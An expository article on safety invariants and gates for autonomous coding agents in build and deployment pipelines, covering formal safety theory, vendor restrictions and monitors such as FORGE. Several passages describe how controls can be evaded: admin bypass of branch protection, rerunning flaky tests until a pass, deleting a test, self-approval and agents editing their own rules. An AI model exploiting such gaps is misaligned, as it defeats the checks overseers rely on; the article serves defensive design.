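# Safety invariants for autonomous coding agents in build and deployment pipelines

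## How an agent's change reaches production, and what a safety invariant is

A coding agent is a language model running in a loop that reads a software repository, edits files and runs commands. Many companies now let agents propose changes to the software their customers use, and some also let them merge and release those changes. Changes reach customers through a pipeline of automated steps that build, test, merge and deploy them. A safety invariant is a condition that must hold at every point of every run, whatever the agent decides. For example, a change must never be merged after its tests have failed.

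### The agent's loop

A language model on its own can only produce text. The software around the model, called the harness, turns some of that text into action. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness builds a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions and a list of tools. The model replies with either a closing message or a request for a tool call, such as running a command and returning its output. If the model requests a tool call, the harness carries it out, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. One user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

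In an example from Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, a model asked to fix failing tests might run the test suite, read the errors, search for the relevant files, edit them and run the tests again. Rerunning the tests catches many mistakes, but that step is left to the model, and nothing in the loop requires it next time.

The model's choice is a sampled output that depends on everything in the prompt, and the prompt keeps changing. When a conversation grows too long, for example, Claude Code replaces it with a summary, which may omit detailed instructions from early on. Suppose, for illustration, that a model follows a rule 999 times out of 1,000, independently each time. Over 1,000 occasions, the chance of at least one breach is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. A better model lowers that chance, but a guarantee has to cover every run.

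The harness is ordinary software, and a tool call has no effect until the harness passes it on, so a program outside the model can always block it. *From Assistance to Agency* (2026), a review of agents in build and deployment pipelines, found that current systems get their safety almost entirely from approval workflows, repository permissions and policy gates, all of which sit outside the model. None of the systems reviewed used formal verification of the agent's behavior. If that is right, a pipeline's safety depends mainly on how strong and complete these outer controls are, and the review found little explicit reasoning about either.

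### From an edit to a running program

Suppose an online shop adds sales tax twice whenever a customer changes the basket, and someone asks an agent to fix it. The agent finds the function and changes one line.

At this point the **edit** exists only in a working copy of the files, and throwing it away costs almost nothing. Claude Code takes a snapshot of each file before editing it, so the user can rewind. (The snapshots cover changes made with the file-editing tools. They miss whatever a shell command did, as Anthropic's *Best practices* warns.)

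The next step is the **commit**, which adds a snapshot of the project to its recorded history. Git, the standard program for keeping such histories, stores content under a hash, a fingerprint computed from the content itself. Different content gets a different hash, so a commit's hash identifies one exact revision. A commit on the agent's own machine is still easy to reverse, and Git's handbook notes that work is easy to lose before it is committed and very hard to lose afterward.

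The **push** copies the commit to a shared server, which makes mistakes much harder to undo. If the agent had also left a database password in the file, deleting it afterwards might not help. GitHub's *Removing sensitive data from a repository* explains that copies can survive in other people's clones and forks (separate copies of the repository), in cached pages and in pull requests. Rewriting the history changes the fingerprint of every later commit, and one colleague with an old clone can bring the password back by accident. GitHub therefore advises revoking the password first. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) also treats the push as the boundary, because people can review and roll back local code, whereas pushed code goes on to automated builds and other users.

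A **pull request** then proposes adding the change to the main branch, the line of history from which the shop releases its software. Closing the request without merging it leaves the main branch unchanged. While the request is open, the server runs **checks**, which are automated tests, scans or reviews that return pass or fail for a given revision. Here, one check might compute the tax on a sample basket.

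The **merge** puts the change into the main branch. Engineers usually undo a merge with a revert, which Git's manual describes as recording new commits that reverse the effect of earlier ones. Reverting one line is easy, but it gets harder as later work comes to depend on that line. The pipeline then packages the code into a **build artifact**, the file that machines actually run, and **deployment** installs that file on the shop's servers. Engineers can usually put the previous version back within minutes, but they cannot unsend the receipts that went out in the meantime, and a faulty change to the database may have destroyed the data they would need to repair it. Similarly, according to Anthropic's guide, the harness can rewind file edits but has no snapshot to restore for actions on databases, outside services and deployments.

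In practice, a change may go through the required check more than once. *Who Approved This?* (2026), a study of a financial-technology startup, follows a pull request of 922 changed lines, chosen because its size and lead time were close to the median for comparable pull requests. It came from an engineer's account, and each of its four change commits carried a line crediting an agent. The required check passed on the pushed revision. A merge script then brought the branch up to date with main, which produced a new revision that the earlier pass didn't cover. The final revision then received an approval and a second pass, and the team lead's account merged it 0.7 minutes later. GitHub's records show the accounts, the revision, the check result and the time, but not who or what decided to approve.

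The order of the stages can vary. GitHub's *About protected branches* describes a setting that requires a successful deployment to a staging environment before the merge. At the startup, one test of the database's access rules ran only after merging, so it could report a fault but not block the merge. An agent with a shell and the right password can alter a production database without making a commit. How hard an action is to undo depends on the action itself, and only loosely on the stage at which it happens.

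### Safety and liveness

The theory behind safety invariants goes back to *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 1977), which deals with programs in which several processes run at once and their steps can interleave in too many ways to test. A repository shared by an agent, a test server, a merge script and a few developers presents much the same problem. The paper divides the properties one might want to prove into safety properties, which state that something will not happen, and liveness properties, which state that something must happen.

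Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made liveness precise and set it beside a formal definition of safety. They treat an execution as an infinite sequence of states, and a property P as a set of executions, namely the acceptable ones. Write σᵢ for the first i states of an execution σ. Then P is a safety property if

σ ∉ P ⇒ there is an i such that, for every continuation β, σᵢβ ∉ P.

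If an execution violates a safety property, it does so at an identifiable point, and nothing that happens later can repair the violation. P is a liveness property if every finite beginning α has some continuation β with αβ ∈ P, so an execution can still satisfy P whatever has happened so far.

"No commit after a failed check" is a safety property because the violation happens at a definite moment, when the agent makes the commit. Deleting the commit a second later may undo all the practical harm, but the execution still contains the forbidden step. A violation can therefore be "irremediable" in the formal sense even if its effects are easy to undo, and a team may well decide to forbid such a step.

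"Every sound change eventually reaches customers" is a liveness property. No finite log can disprove it, because a change that has not shipped could still ship later. Adding a deadline, such as one day, makes it a safety property, because any violation then happens at an identifiable moment, when the day ends and the change has not shipped.

Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, the requirement that the tax fix pass its check and then merge combines the safety property "no merge before a pass" with the liveness property "a merge eventually happens". Teams need both because, as the newsletter Computer Things points out, a system that does nothing satisfies every safety property. A pipeline that refused all changes would be safe in this sense but useless to the shop.

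### From a rule about history to an invariant

Lamport calls an assertion invariant if it is always true during execution. Put another way, it is true in every reachable state, meaning every state that some permitted sequence of steps can produce from the start. To prove that an assertion is invariant, it is enough to show that it holds at the start and that no step can take the system from a state where it holds to one where it fails. (If it holds but is too weak to carry itself through each step, one proves a stronger assertion that implies it.)

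The commit rule as written is not an invariant, because it depends on what happened earlier, while an invariant is a condition on a single state. Two working copies can contain identical files even though the tests just failed in one and passed in the other. The rule forbids a commit in the first and allows it in the second, but the files alone don't show which is which.

Lamport's own example shows how a claim that seems to be about a sequence of events can be restated as one about present values. One process puts messages into a buffer with room for b of them, and another takes them out. The claim to prove is that nobody ever adds to a full buffer or takes from an empty one. Lamport adds two "fictitious variables", ms and mr, which count the messages sent and received. With n = ms − mr, the claim becomes 0 ≤ n ≤ b.

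The same trick works for commits. The state needs a few extra entries:

- r is a revision, identified by the fingerprint of its content.
- result(r) is the latest recorded check result for r: none, fail or pass.
- H is the set of revisions committed since the rule came into force.
- basis(r) is the result on record at the moment r was committed.

The invariant is that basis(r) = pass for every r in H. At the start H is empty, so the condition holds trivially. Editing a file changes neither H nor basis. Running a check changes only result(r). A commit adds r to H, and if some mechanism refuses every commit for which result(r) is not pass, the condition still holds after the commit. Lamport's formalism allows a process to choose any of its possible next steps, and the proof has to cover every choice. This suits a language model, because the argument doesn't depend on the model's judgment. The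 argument does assume that no commit avoids the mechanism and that every recorded pass is true.

The formula forbids a commit when no check ran, whereas the English sentence "no commit after a failed check" permits one. Refusing when a check is missing, broken or ambiguous is known as failing closed. The formula uses basis instead of result(r) because results can accumulate. According to GitHub's *Commit Status API*, the announcement of the feature that attaches check results to commits, nobody can alter an existing status, but a commit can have any number of them. If the invariant used result(r), a rerun that failed next week would make it false even if nobody had committed anything since.

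Tying the result to the exact revision also prevents a pass on old code from being applied to new code. *Ouroboros* (2026), which presents a coding agent that develops its own code, takes a fingerprint of the pending change before and after review and aborts the commit if the two differ. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* applies a similar rule at the push, where a security scan counts only for the edits it covered, so a scan run before an edit doesn't count for that edit.

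### Instruction, permission, gate and invariant

People use the word "guardrail" for several things that offer very different assurances. The commit rule could appear as any of them.

A safety invariant can be written as an instruction in a rules file, which is a text file in the repository that tells the agent how to behave. An example is "run the tests before committing, and do not commit if they fail." Anthropic describes its own rules files as "context, not enforced configuration". If two instructions conflict, the model may pick one arbitrarily, and it follows instructions less reliably when the file is long. Instructions are still worth writing because most of an agent's good behavior comes from them, but they cannot block an action.

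A permission setting determines which tool calls the harness allows, which it refuses and which it asks a person to approve. The harness enforces the setting regardless of what the model decides. But the setting applies to the request, not to the state of the project. It can forbid all commits or require a person to confirm each one, but it can't allow a commit only if the tests passed. A setting that matches the text of a command covers the usual way of writing that command, but not every way of running the same program. Anthropic says such a rule is not a security boundary around the program and recommends a sandbox, which restricts access to files and the network however the command is worded.

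A gate is a mechanism outside the model that blocks an action unless a condition holds. It can be a hook, which is a program that runs automatically before or after an action and may block it. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) lists hooks in the coding agents and agent-based editors OpenHands, Codex, Claude Code, Cursor and Windsurf. A gate can also sit on the server, as with a protected branch, a line of history that can change only under conditions the server enforces. *AgentAssay* (2026) defines a deployment gate as a function that takes test verdicts and test coverage and returns deploy, block or manual review. If a verdict is inconclusive, the change is held until a person reviews it and decides.

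Some checks look like gates but do not always block what fails them. When GitHub first attached check results to commits, a bad result produced a warning beside the merge button, but the button still worked. Claude Code has a hook that keeps the agent from ending its turn until a script passes. *Best practices* calls it a deterministic gate, but after eight consecutive blocks the harness overrides the hook and ends the turn. The override is a sensible way to keep a stuck agent from running forever, but it favors liveness, so "the turn never ends with failing tests" is not an invariant. A team that needs the tests to pass has to put a gate later in the pipeline, such as at the merge.

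A gate exists to enforce an invariant. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) describes gates that block progress until invariants are satisfied, which separates the mechanism from the condition. A gate tests its condition at one point in the pipeline, at one moment, whereas an invariant is a claim about every reachable state. A gate can therefore work as designed while the invariant fails. For example, GitHub's branch protection does not apply to repository administrators by default, so an agent working through an administrator's account could merge a change whose required check had failed. If the invariant is meant to cover administrators, the owner has to extend the rules to them. GitHub also accepts a required check that ended as skipped or neutral, so the gate ensures only that no required check failed. A team that wants to ensure the tests ran and passed needs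 a gate that also confirms they ran.

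## Which actions are forbidden, and why these

Papers and vendors' documentation treat only a handful of restrictions on coding agents as non-negotiable, although a team could build a gate around almost any preference about code. The same restrictions recur across competing products. Most have the form "never do X unless Y holds", where Y is either a recorded fact or an approval from someone other than the agent, and few are outright bans. In the table, promotion means moving a build to a wider audience, for example from a small trial group to all customers.

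| Restriction on the agent | Harm it prevents | What permits the action |
|---|---|---|
| No commit, merge or promotion without passing checks | Broken or vulnerable code reaches customers, perhaps because of a pass that belonged to different code | A recorded pass for that exact revision |
| No direct write to a protected branch, and no rewriting of shared history | Code skips review, or colleagues lose work and a reliable record of changes | A pull request that meets the branch's conditions |
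| No change to the checks, the pipeline or the agent's own rules | One edit removes the protection from every later change | Approval from someone outside the run |
| No approving its own work | A mistake or a planted flaw meets no second judgment | Approval from someone who neither wrote nor requested the change |
| No standing production credentials | A confused or hijacked agent acts directly on live systems | A short-lived credential for one task and one environment |
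| No irreversible deletion | Permanent loss of data | Authorization that names what the agent may delete |
| No action while the state is ambiguous | The agent acts on a guess and nothing stops it | Evidence that settles the matter, or a person's decision |

### How papers and vendors state them

*AI-Augmented CI/CD Pipelines* (Baqar, Naqvi and Khanda, 2025) proposes a pipeline in which agents decide whether to retry a test, roll back a release or promote it. A policy engine, a separate program that checks each proposed action against written rules, can overrule them. One of its hard constraints is "never promote with critical CVEs", where CVEs are entries in the public catalog of known software vulnerabilities and "critical" is the top severity rating. The constraint is supposed to apply however confident the agent is. But the pseudocode tests confidence first, so an unsure agent's decision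 goes to a person before the program checks the hard constraints, and that person could approve a release the rule forbids. The rule also doesn't compare the release with the version already running. Read literally, it would block a release that fixes one critical flaw but still contains another, leaving customers with the worse version.

Vendors say little about failed tests. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model, called the classifier, reviews actions in place of the user. Anthropic's published list of actions blocked by default in this mode includes disabling the automated checks but has no entry for committing after a failed test. GitHub's Copilot cloud agent has to satisfy the required checks set by the repository's owner. Google's agent, Jules, commits as part of its response to failures. Google's *Auto-Fixing CI Failures and configure Jules to commit as you* (2026) describes a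 loop in which Jules receives the error from a failed check on its pull request, works out a fix and resubmits. The failed attempts do little harm on a separate branch. The rule about passing checks therefore applies mostly at the merge, and a team that wants it to apply at the commit has to enforce it there itself.

GitHub confines its agent to a single branch and states that the agent "cannot approve or merge a pull request". Google lets users publish Jules's work as a new branch or a pull request (Google, 2025). Its *FAQ* for Jules has no rule about who may merge that work and mainly reminds users that they are responsible for the code they run.

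Anthropic has loosened Claude Code's default rules on direct pushes. An earlier version, which the software developer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog, blocked pushes to the default branch (usually the main one) because "this bypasses pull request review". Anthropic later allowed routine pushes to that branch, and since version 2.1.211 the classifier has allowed pushes to nearly any branch of the working repository. The rules still block force pushes, which overwrite history that colleagues may already have copied. They also block "Merging a pull request no human has approved" but allow a push that puts the same code on the main branch without a pull request. Anthropic notes that the server's branch protection still applies. In a repository without it, nothing else requires a review, so the owner should set it up before letting an agent push.

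Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, has the firmest rule against an agent changing its own limits. Kiro's *Permissions* lists "Hardcoded security invariants" that no configuration can alter, and one of them stops the agent from writing to its own permission files. A person must approve writes to Git's internal directory, hooks and agent profiles, except in Kiro's cloud sandbox, where a user can waive approval in advance. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the default sandbox in Codex makes the agent's configuration and Git's internal directory read-only. Commits need approval because they write to that directory. Claude Code ignores auto-mode rules stored in the repository because, Anthropic explains, a checked-in file "could otherwise inject its own allow rules".

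Similar restrictions protect the pipeline. By default, GitHub doesn't run automated workflows on the agent's pull requests until someone with write access approves them. Workflows can have access to secrets, so GitHub tells reviewers to be "especially alert" to changes in workflow files. Claude Code's list also covers removing or weakening a test that guards security behavior, such as access control. That entry might not cover deleting the online shop's sales-tax test.

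The rule against approving one's own work also applies to the person who gave the agent the task. GitHub lets that person approve the pull request but does not count the approval toward the required number. GitLab names the person who triggered the agent as the author of the merge request, its term for a pull request. GitLab's *Composite identity* explains that, for compliance purposes, "prompting an AI system to write code is equivalent to writing the code yourself". Frameworks such as SOC 2, an auditing standard, and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act typically bar one person from both writing a change and approving it for production. If GitLab named the agent as author, an engineer could have the agent write a change and then approve it as if they were an independent reviewer.

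Scheduled runs don't fit this scheme well, because nobody triggers them. GitHub attributes their pull requests to whoever created the automation. On GitLab they run under a dedicated service account, and only that account's role limits what they can do.

Anthropic's *CI/CD integration and deployment*, a lesson for engineering teams, states the rule for live systems: "the agent may act up to the production gate and cannot pass it". Agent jobs hold short-lived tokens and, by default, no production credentials. In the lesson's example of an insurer's customer portal, the job that releases to staging (a rehearsal copy of the live system) holds only the staging token, so the production server would refuse it. The agent deploys freely in development, but a release manager has to authorize each production release. The agent may roll back production to the previous version without asking, because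 the organization approved that procedure in advance. Codex's cloud version removes secrets before the agent starts work. Google's *Meet your new AI coding teammate* suggests giving the agent its own identity with only the permissions it needs.

The usual safeguard against unwanted deletion is a request for approval. GitLab's *Agent tool governance*, which covers a beta feature, sorts tools into read, write and delete. Its default table allows read tools and requires approval for write and delete tools. It also states that a tool with no configured rule defaults to "Always Allow", so it is safer to set the rule for deletion explicitly. Codex asks before every call to an outside tool that labels itself destructive, even if the tool also labels itself read-only. This works only if the labels are accurate. Claude Code blocks "Irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session", and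 a vague approval does not lift a block on a destructive action. In Anthropic's example, a request to "clean up the repo" does not authorize a force push, but a request to force-push a particular branch does.

Several products also block actions when they cannot complete a safety check. Claude Code blocks some bulk deletions if the classifier cannot work out which files they would remove, and allows them once the agent names the exact path. In Gemini CLI, Google's terminal agent, the *Policy engine* treats "ask the user" as a refusal when no user is present. GitLab's agents get no tools if the service that looks up the rules keeps failing. Codex does not run an action if its automatic reviewer fails or times out.

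Baqar and colleagues apply the same idea to live systems, where their agents take no action on a deployment's health while the alerts are noisy. This is harder to defend, because a failing system may well produce noisy alerts, and leaving it alone also has consequences. The rule works better if the agents call a person when they hold back.

### Data-plane and control-plane authority

*From Assistance to Agency* offers a more general way to describe the rule against changing checks, pipelines and agents' rules. Data-plane authority is the power to act within a pipeline, for example by writing a patch or rerunning a test. Control-plane authority is the power to change the pipeline itself, including its workflow definitions, approval gates, deployment policies and the thresholds that trigger a rollback. An agent that corrects the shop's tax function uses data-plane authority, but it would be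 using control-plane authority if it also reduced the number of approvals a tax change needs.

The review's main finding is that no system it examined delegates control-plane authority without human approval. The research prototypes include Repairnator, which watches for failed builds and submits patches as pull requests, and RepairAgent, which plans a repair over many steps and chooses its own tools. The commercial examples include GitHub, GitLab, Amazon Q and Google, along with smaller products that repair failed builds. The agents differ a good deal in how much they plan, but each proposes a change and a person decides whether to merge it.

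The paper also observes that agents can take only a narrow set of actions and that evaluation lags behind deployment. SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark, measures whether an agent can resolve a reported problem with a patch, which is a data-plane skill. The paper found no standard test environment for pipelines that includes approval gates, policy limits and human overrides. It proposes that benchmarks report how often an agent breaks its action limits and how often people must intervene, alongside the share of failures it repairs. An agent could score well on repairs while making more work for reviewers or causing a series of rollbacks.

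The paper's concern about the control plane is partly that one bad change there can affect every later release. It is also that an agent's authority can grow gradually. A team might first let an agent write patches, then edit workflow definitions, then adjust deployment thresholds. Each step can look reasonable on its own, but together they can move release decisions from people to the agent without anyone having decided on that.

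The main finding has limited support because the paper uses examples chosen to illustrate capabilities, rather than a systematic review, and could easily have missed a counterexample. It also relies partly on vendors' documents, which it acknowledges "may be incomplete or marketing-influenced" and which describe a product's intended use better than what customers do with it.

Some cases are also hard to classify. The test agent in Baqar and colleagues' design can quarantine an unreliable test, up to a budget. This alters the gate because the test no longer blocks later changes, even though quarantining sounds as local as a rerun. Claude Code's current defaults raise a similar problem. They block the agent from disabling the checks or making workflow edits that would leak secrets, but other workflow edits can apparently reach an unprotected main branch without human approval. The finding is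 good evidence of what vendors were advertising in early 2026, but weaker evidence that agents never hold control-plane authority in practice.

### What makes a restriction core

Stopping an agent to ask a person costs time, so it should be worth that cost. Suppose an approval takes w dollars of someone's time, the proposed action is a mistake with probability p, the mistake would cost L dollars, and the reviewer catches a fraction q of mistakes. Asking is worthwhile if

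pqL > w, or equivalently L > w/(pq).

With w = $5, p = 1/1,000 and a reviewer who catches everything, the threshold is $5,000. The loss from deleting a temporary file is always far below that, while the loss from deleting the shop's order history almost certainly exceeds it. If a mistake is easy to undo, L is only the cost of undoing it plus any damage in the meantime. If nobody can undo it, L is large and hard to estimate, and the team gets no second attempt if it guessed p wrongly. This is why deletion, force pushes and production credentials are restricted, why an agent may commit freely on its own branch, and why Anthropic's lesson allows it to roll back production without asking.

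The restriction on editing checks needs a different argument, because a deleted test is easy to restore. Suppose the agent deletes the shop's tax test. The remaining tests pass, the merge gate works as designed, and the records satisfy the invariant for this change and every later one. Until somebody notices that the test is gone, the errors it would have caught can get through. A restriction that other restrictions depend on is therefore at least as important as they are. It also has to cover the place where it is written down, or the agent could remove the restriction and then do what it forbade. Kiro solves this by building the restriction into the product, and Anthropic does so by reading auto-mode rules only from outside the repository.

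A gate can also enforce only what a program can decide. A program can determine whether a revision has a recorded pass or whether the author and the approver are the same account. It can't settle whether a change is sensible, and none of these documents makes good judgment a hard constraint. Passing checks are on the list largely because a program can verify them. A bad merge is often reversible, but looking up the result takes almost no effort, and there is rarely a good reason to ship a revision that has failed.

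A rule can be easy to decide and still make a poor invariant. A program can easily count the changed lines in a diff, but a 400-line limit would block a harmless renaming across many files and allow a one-line change that empties a database table. It would also have stopped more than half of the comparable pull requests at the financial-technology startup, where 922 lines was close to the median. The exact limit is arbitrary, so a team can pick a number that suits its reviewers and change it later.

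Baqar and colleagues keep limits of this sort separate from their hard constraints. If the estimated probability that a test is unreliable is above 0.8 and test coverage has not changed, the agent may retry the test up to N times, where N varies with system load. Their four trust tiers also loosen limits as an agent builds a record. At the lowest tier, the agent only makes recommendations, and at the second, a person approves every action. At the third, it can act alone within bounds, such as rolling back a release that serves at most 20% of traffic. The top tier, which lets the agent promote releases by itself, requires a 95% success rate and no policy violations over 100 deployments.

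An agent that broke a policy in 3% of deployments, independently each time, would still have about a 5% chance (0.97¹⁰⁰) of a clean record over 100 deployments. Such a record may justify wider limits, but it doesn't justify dropping a hard constraint. The case study cannot settle the matter either, because it stopped at the third tier after eight weeks and its reported results are partly simulated.

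The distinction between core and tunable rules is somewhat imprecise. Even "never promote with critical CVEs" depends on a chosen severity cutoff, and GitHub's agent checks new dependencies for vulnerabilities rated high as well as critical. The important requirement is that the agent cannot change the cutoff during a run.

For most actions in the table, "non-negotiable" means that the agent cannot authorize itself to take them, not that nobody may. Anthropic divides the classifier's blocks into those that apply unconditionally and those that a user can clear with a sufficiently specific request. The only built-in unconditional rule is against sending sensitive data out. Force pushes and production deployments are in the other group. Administrators can add more unconditional rules, and OpenAI (2026) describes a similar layer of requirements for Codex that "users cannot override".

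### Whether a person must approve every merge

GitHub requires a person to review and merge its agent's pull requests, and the systems in *From Assistance to Agency* follow the same pattern. The main reason is that checks find only what someone thought to test for. A change with a subtle vulnerability can pass all of them, and the merge is often a person's last chance to look at the code before it ships. Companies under frameworks that separate authors from approvers also need a record of approval by a second party.

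The main objection is that people cannot keep up with the reviewing. Boonstra (2026), an engineer in Google Cloud's Office of the CTO, reports that coding with AI has shifted the bottleneck from writing software to reviewing it. Overloaded reviewers may also stop looking closely. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, which the company takes as a sign that many click through by reflex.

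That figure is suggestive but weak evidence, because a perfectly careful user would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless. The threshold in the earlier example depends on q, the share of bad requests that people refuse, which can't be inferred from an approval rate. The prompts also concern single commands in the middle of a task, whereas a merge comes up less often and comes with test results. Anthropic was also making the case for a feature that replaces most of these prompts. Still, if q did fall to one in ten, the threshold would rise from $5,000 to $50,000, which is a reason to ask less often and about more serious things.

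Some vendors are experimenting with AI reviewers. Codex can send approval requests to a second agent. OpenAI calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant" because the sandbox's limits stay the same. GitLab's feature proposal *Support request for changes and approvals with Duo Code Review* would let administrators choose whether an AI reviewer's approvals count toward the required number, but advises keeping AI reviews advisory in regulated settings. Other designs require no approval for some changes, and in at least one ticket-driven system, agents already merge some of their own work.

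By the criteria above, human approval of every merge is a weaker candidate for the core list than the other restrictions, because teams can usually revert a merge and a program can confirm that an account approved a revision but not that anyone read it. The case for requiring approval is much stronger if the merge changes the checks or the pipeline, if it automatically triggers something irreversible such as a database migration, or if the company's auditors require it. For a one-line tax fix by a team that can roll back within minutes, approval looks more like a tunable limit, which the team might relax as its agents build up a track record.

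If the requirement for human approval of merges is relaxed, something has to decide which merges still need it. An agent that makes this decision, or can edit the file that defines the categories, has control-plane authority over its own approvals. The sorting rule would therefore need the same protection as the checks.

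## What can be enforced in principle

A gate can enforce some restrictions on a coding agent in every run, but there are others that no gate can enforce. Computer scientists had largely worked out which restrictions are enforceable long before coding agents existed, while looking for ways to contain untrusted programs and users.

### The reference monitor

In the early 1970s, the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share the same computers safely. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) presents an expert panel's plan for doing this. The panel assumed that a user might be malicious and could run any program, so the protection could not depend on the programs being safe. It proposed a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt to use a file, a device or another program against a list of what the user may do. For a coding agent,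 the list would cover branches, credentials and servers.

The mechanism must be tamper-proof, run on every attempt, and be small enough for people to analyze and test completely. Anderson applied these requirements to a Honeywell computer whose hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory. The hardware suspended that check while the operating system was acting on the program's behalf, so the check did not run on every attempt. The operating system did not qualify as the monitor either, because with its supporting software it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, too many to analyze completely.

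A harness that passes commands to a shell has a similar weakness. It can check the command, but the programs that the command starts run unchecked unless a sandbox or a server also restricts them. Those programs are far too large to count as part of the gate.

Anderson also warned against relying on break-in tests, because expert testers who fail to get past the controls may have missed a flaw. An agent's clean record likewise doesn't rule out undiscovered flaws.

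### Which rules a monitor can enforce

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, studied monitors that see each step a program is about to take and can halt the program, but have no information about what it would do later or would have done in other circumstances. Schneider proved that even when these monitors work perfectly, they can enforce only safety properties, which are rules whose violations happen at an identifiable point.

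The proof uses three conditions. A monitor observes one execution at a time, so whether an execution satisfies the rule must depend on that execution alone. If the steps so far break the rule, the monitor has to stop the program there, because the program could end before a later step made up for the violation. An execution that has broken the rule therefore cannot satisfy it by continuing. Finally, a monitor that rejects an execution has to do so after a finite number of steps. Together, these conditions define a safety property.

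"Every sound change eventually reaches customers" fails this test because it is a liveness property. "The agent's output reveals nothing about the production password" fails because it depends on what the agent would have written if the password had been different, which can't be determined from a single run. A monitor can instead enforce a stricter rule, such as "the agent never reads the password", but this also blocks some harmless runs.

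Some safety properties are also unenforceable. A gate cannot enforce a one-day deadline for shipping sound changes, for instance, because it cannot stop time from passing. Schneider gives the example of a limit on how many seconds a user may wait for a resource. If the limit counts the program's steps instead of seconds, a monitor can enforce it by halting the program.

*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) separates the actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. A rule is enforceable only if every violation happens at an action the monitor can prevent. One of the paper's examples forbids logins for three time units after a failure. The monitor can't prevent the failure or stop time from passing, but it can refuse the login. A rule against committing when tests fail works the same way, since the gate needs control over the commit but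 not over whether the tests fail. By contrast, a hook on a developer's laptop cannot enforce "nobody weakens the branch protection", because an administrator changes that setting on the server.

Besides halting a program, a monitor can insert actions of its own and suppress the program's, as modeled in *More Enforceable Security Policies* (Bauer, Ligatti and Walker, 2002). *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) proved that such monitors can enforce some rules that are not safety properties. One such rule is that any run that takes an action must eventually perform an audit. The monitor holds back the program's actions while the program continues as if they had happened, and releases them once the audit takes place. The monitor doesn't make the audit happen, but if it never does, none of the actions are released, and a run with no actions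 satisfies the rule.

Pull requests work similarly. The agent commits to its own branch, and nothing reaches the main branch until the checks pass. A gate that runs the tests itself when the agent tries to commit uses the power to insert actions.

Holding actions back works only if the outside world doesn't have to respond to them. Ligatti and colleagues point out that a monitor can't pretend to send an email, wait for the reply and then decide whether to send it. A change to a live database has the same problem, so a gate has to decide before the change runs. None of these powers lets a monitor produce a correct tax fix, so whether a sound change ever ships still depends on the agent.

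Ligatti and colleagues also set two standards for a monitor. It is sound if everything it lets through obeys the rule, and transparent if it leaves runs that already obey the rule unchanged. A gate that refuses every commit is sound but not transparent, because it also blocks commits that obey the rule.

### Two readings of the commit rule

Schneider represents enforceable rules as small state machines. For example, a rule that forbids a program from sending messages after it has read a file needs two states, "no file read" and "file read", and the second has no transition for sending. The monitor runs the machine alongside the program and stops any step for which the current state has no transition, either by halting the program or by refusing the step, as a hook does.

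The commit rule also needs only two states, but "no commit after a failed check" can be read in two ways that produce different machines. Each row below is one state, and the entries show where each event leads.

| Reading | State | Edit | Check fails | Check passes | Commit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No commit after a failure | Clear (start) | Clear | Failed | Clear | Allowed |
| | Failed | Failed | Failed | Clear | Refused |
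| No commit without a pass covering every edit | Unchecked (start) | Unchecked | Unchecked | Passed | Refused |
| | Passed | Unchecked | Unchecked | Passed | Allowed |

If the agent edits the online shop's tax function and never runs the test, the "after a failure" machine stays in Clear and allows the commit. It does the same if the test program crashes before reporting a result, or if the agent passes the test, edits the function again and commits without retesting. The "covering every edit" machine blocks the commit in all three cases.

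A monitor can enforce either reading, so the team has to decide which one it means. The "covering every edit" machine is stricter. It allows a commit only when the latest check passed, and the other machine would allow that commit too, so enforcing the stricter rule enforces both. But the stricter rule also blocks harmless commits, such as a corrected typo in the documentation or unfinished work the agent is saving, and nobody can commit at all if the test server is down. It therefore often makes sense to apply the stricter rule at the push or the merge and let the agent commit freely on its own branch.

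Both machines rely on the latest result, so a chance pass on a rerun can override an earlier failure. If a faulty function has a 10% chance of passing an unreliable test each time, an agent has about a 52% chance (1 − 0.9⁷) of getting a pass within seven runs. Baqar and colleagues cap retries at two attempts per test suite before production, with an optional third after a supervisor's review. With two runs in total, the chance of a pass would be 19%.

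### FORGE and the push gate

Two states are enough when one agent and one check run in sequence. With several agents or scanners, the gate needs a record of which scan followed which edit. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* presents FORGE, a monitor that keeps this record as an event graph. Every message, tool call and tool result is a point in the graph, with arrows to the later events it may have influenced. Before an action runs, FORGE traces the arrows backward from it and tests that history against the team's rules.

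The rules are in Datalog, a language for deriving new facts from known ones. Given a finite set of facts, a Datalog program of the kind FORGE uses always finishes and gives a single answer. In plain English, the core of the push gate is:

- A scan has passed if the scanner's own output reports a pass.
- An edit is covered if a passing scan depends on it, meaning that arrows lead from the edit to the scan.
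- Deny a push if any recent edit is not covered.

If the rules derive a denial, FORGE blocks the action, even if another rule allows it. This is known as deny-overrides. If the rules derive only a permission, the action goes ahead. If they derive neither, FORGE applies the team's chosen default. A team that wants FORGE to fail closed on actions its rules don't mention has to make refusal the default.

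The table follows an agent that makes two edits, treating the required scans as one.

| Event | Edits not covered | Would FORGE allow a push now? |
|---|---|---|
| Edit 1 | 1 | No |
| Scan passes | None | Yes |
| Edit 2 | 2 | No |
| Agent tries to push | 2 | No, and FORGE refuses |
| New scan passes | None | Yes |
| Agent tries again | None | Yes, and the push goes through |

The old scan still counts for edit 1, but it can't cover edit 2, which came later. The new scan depends on both edits.

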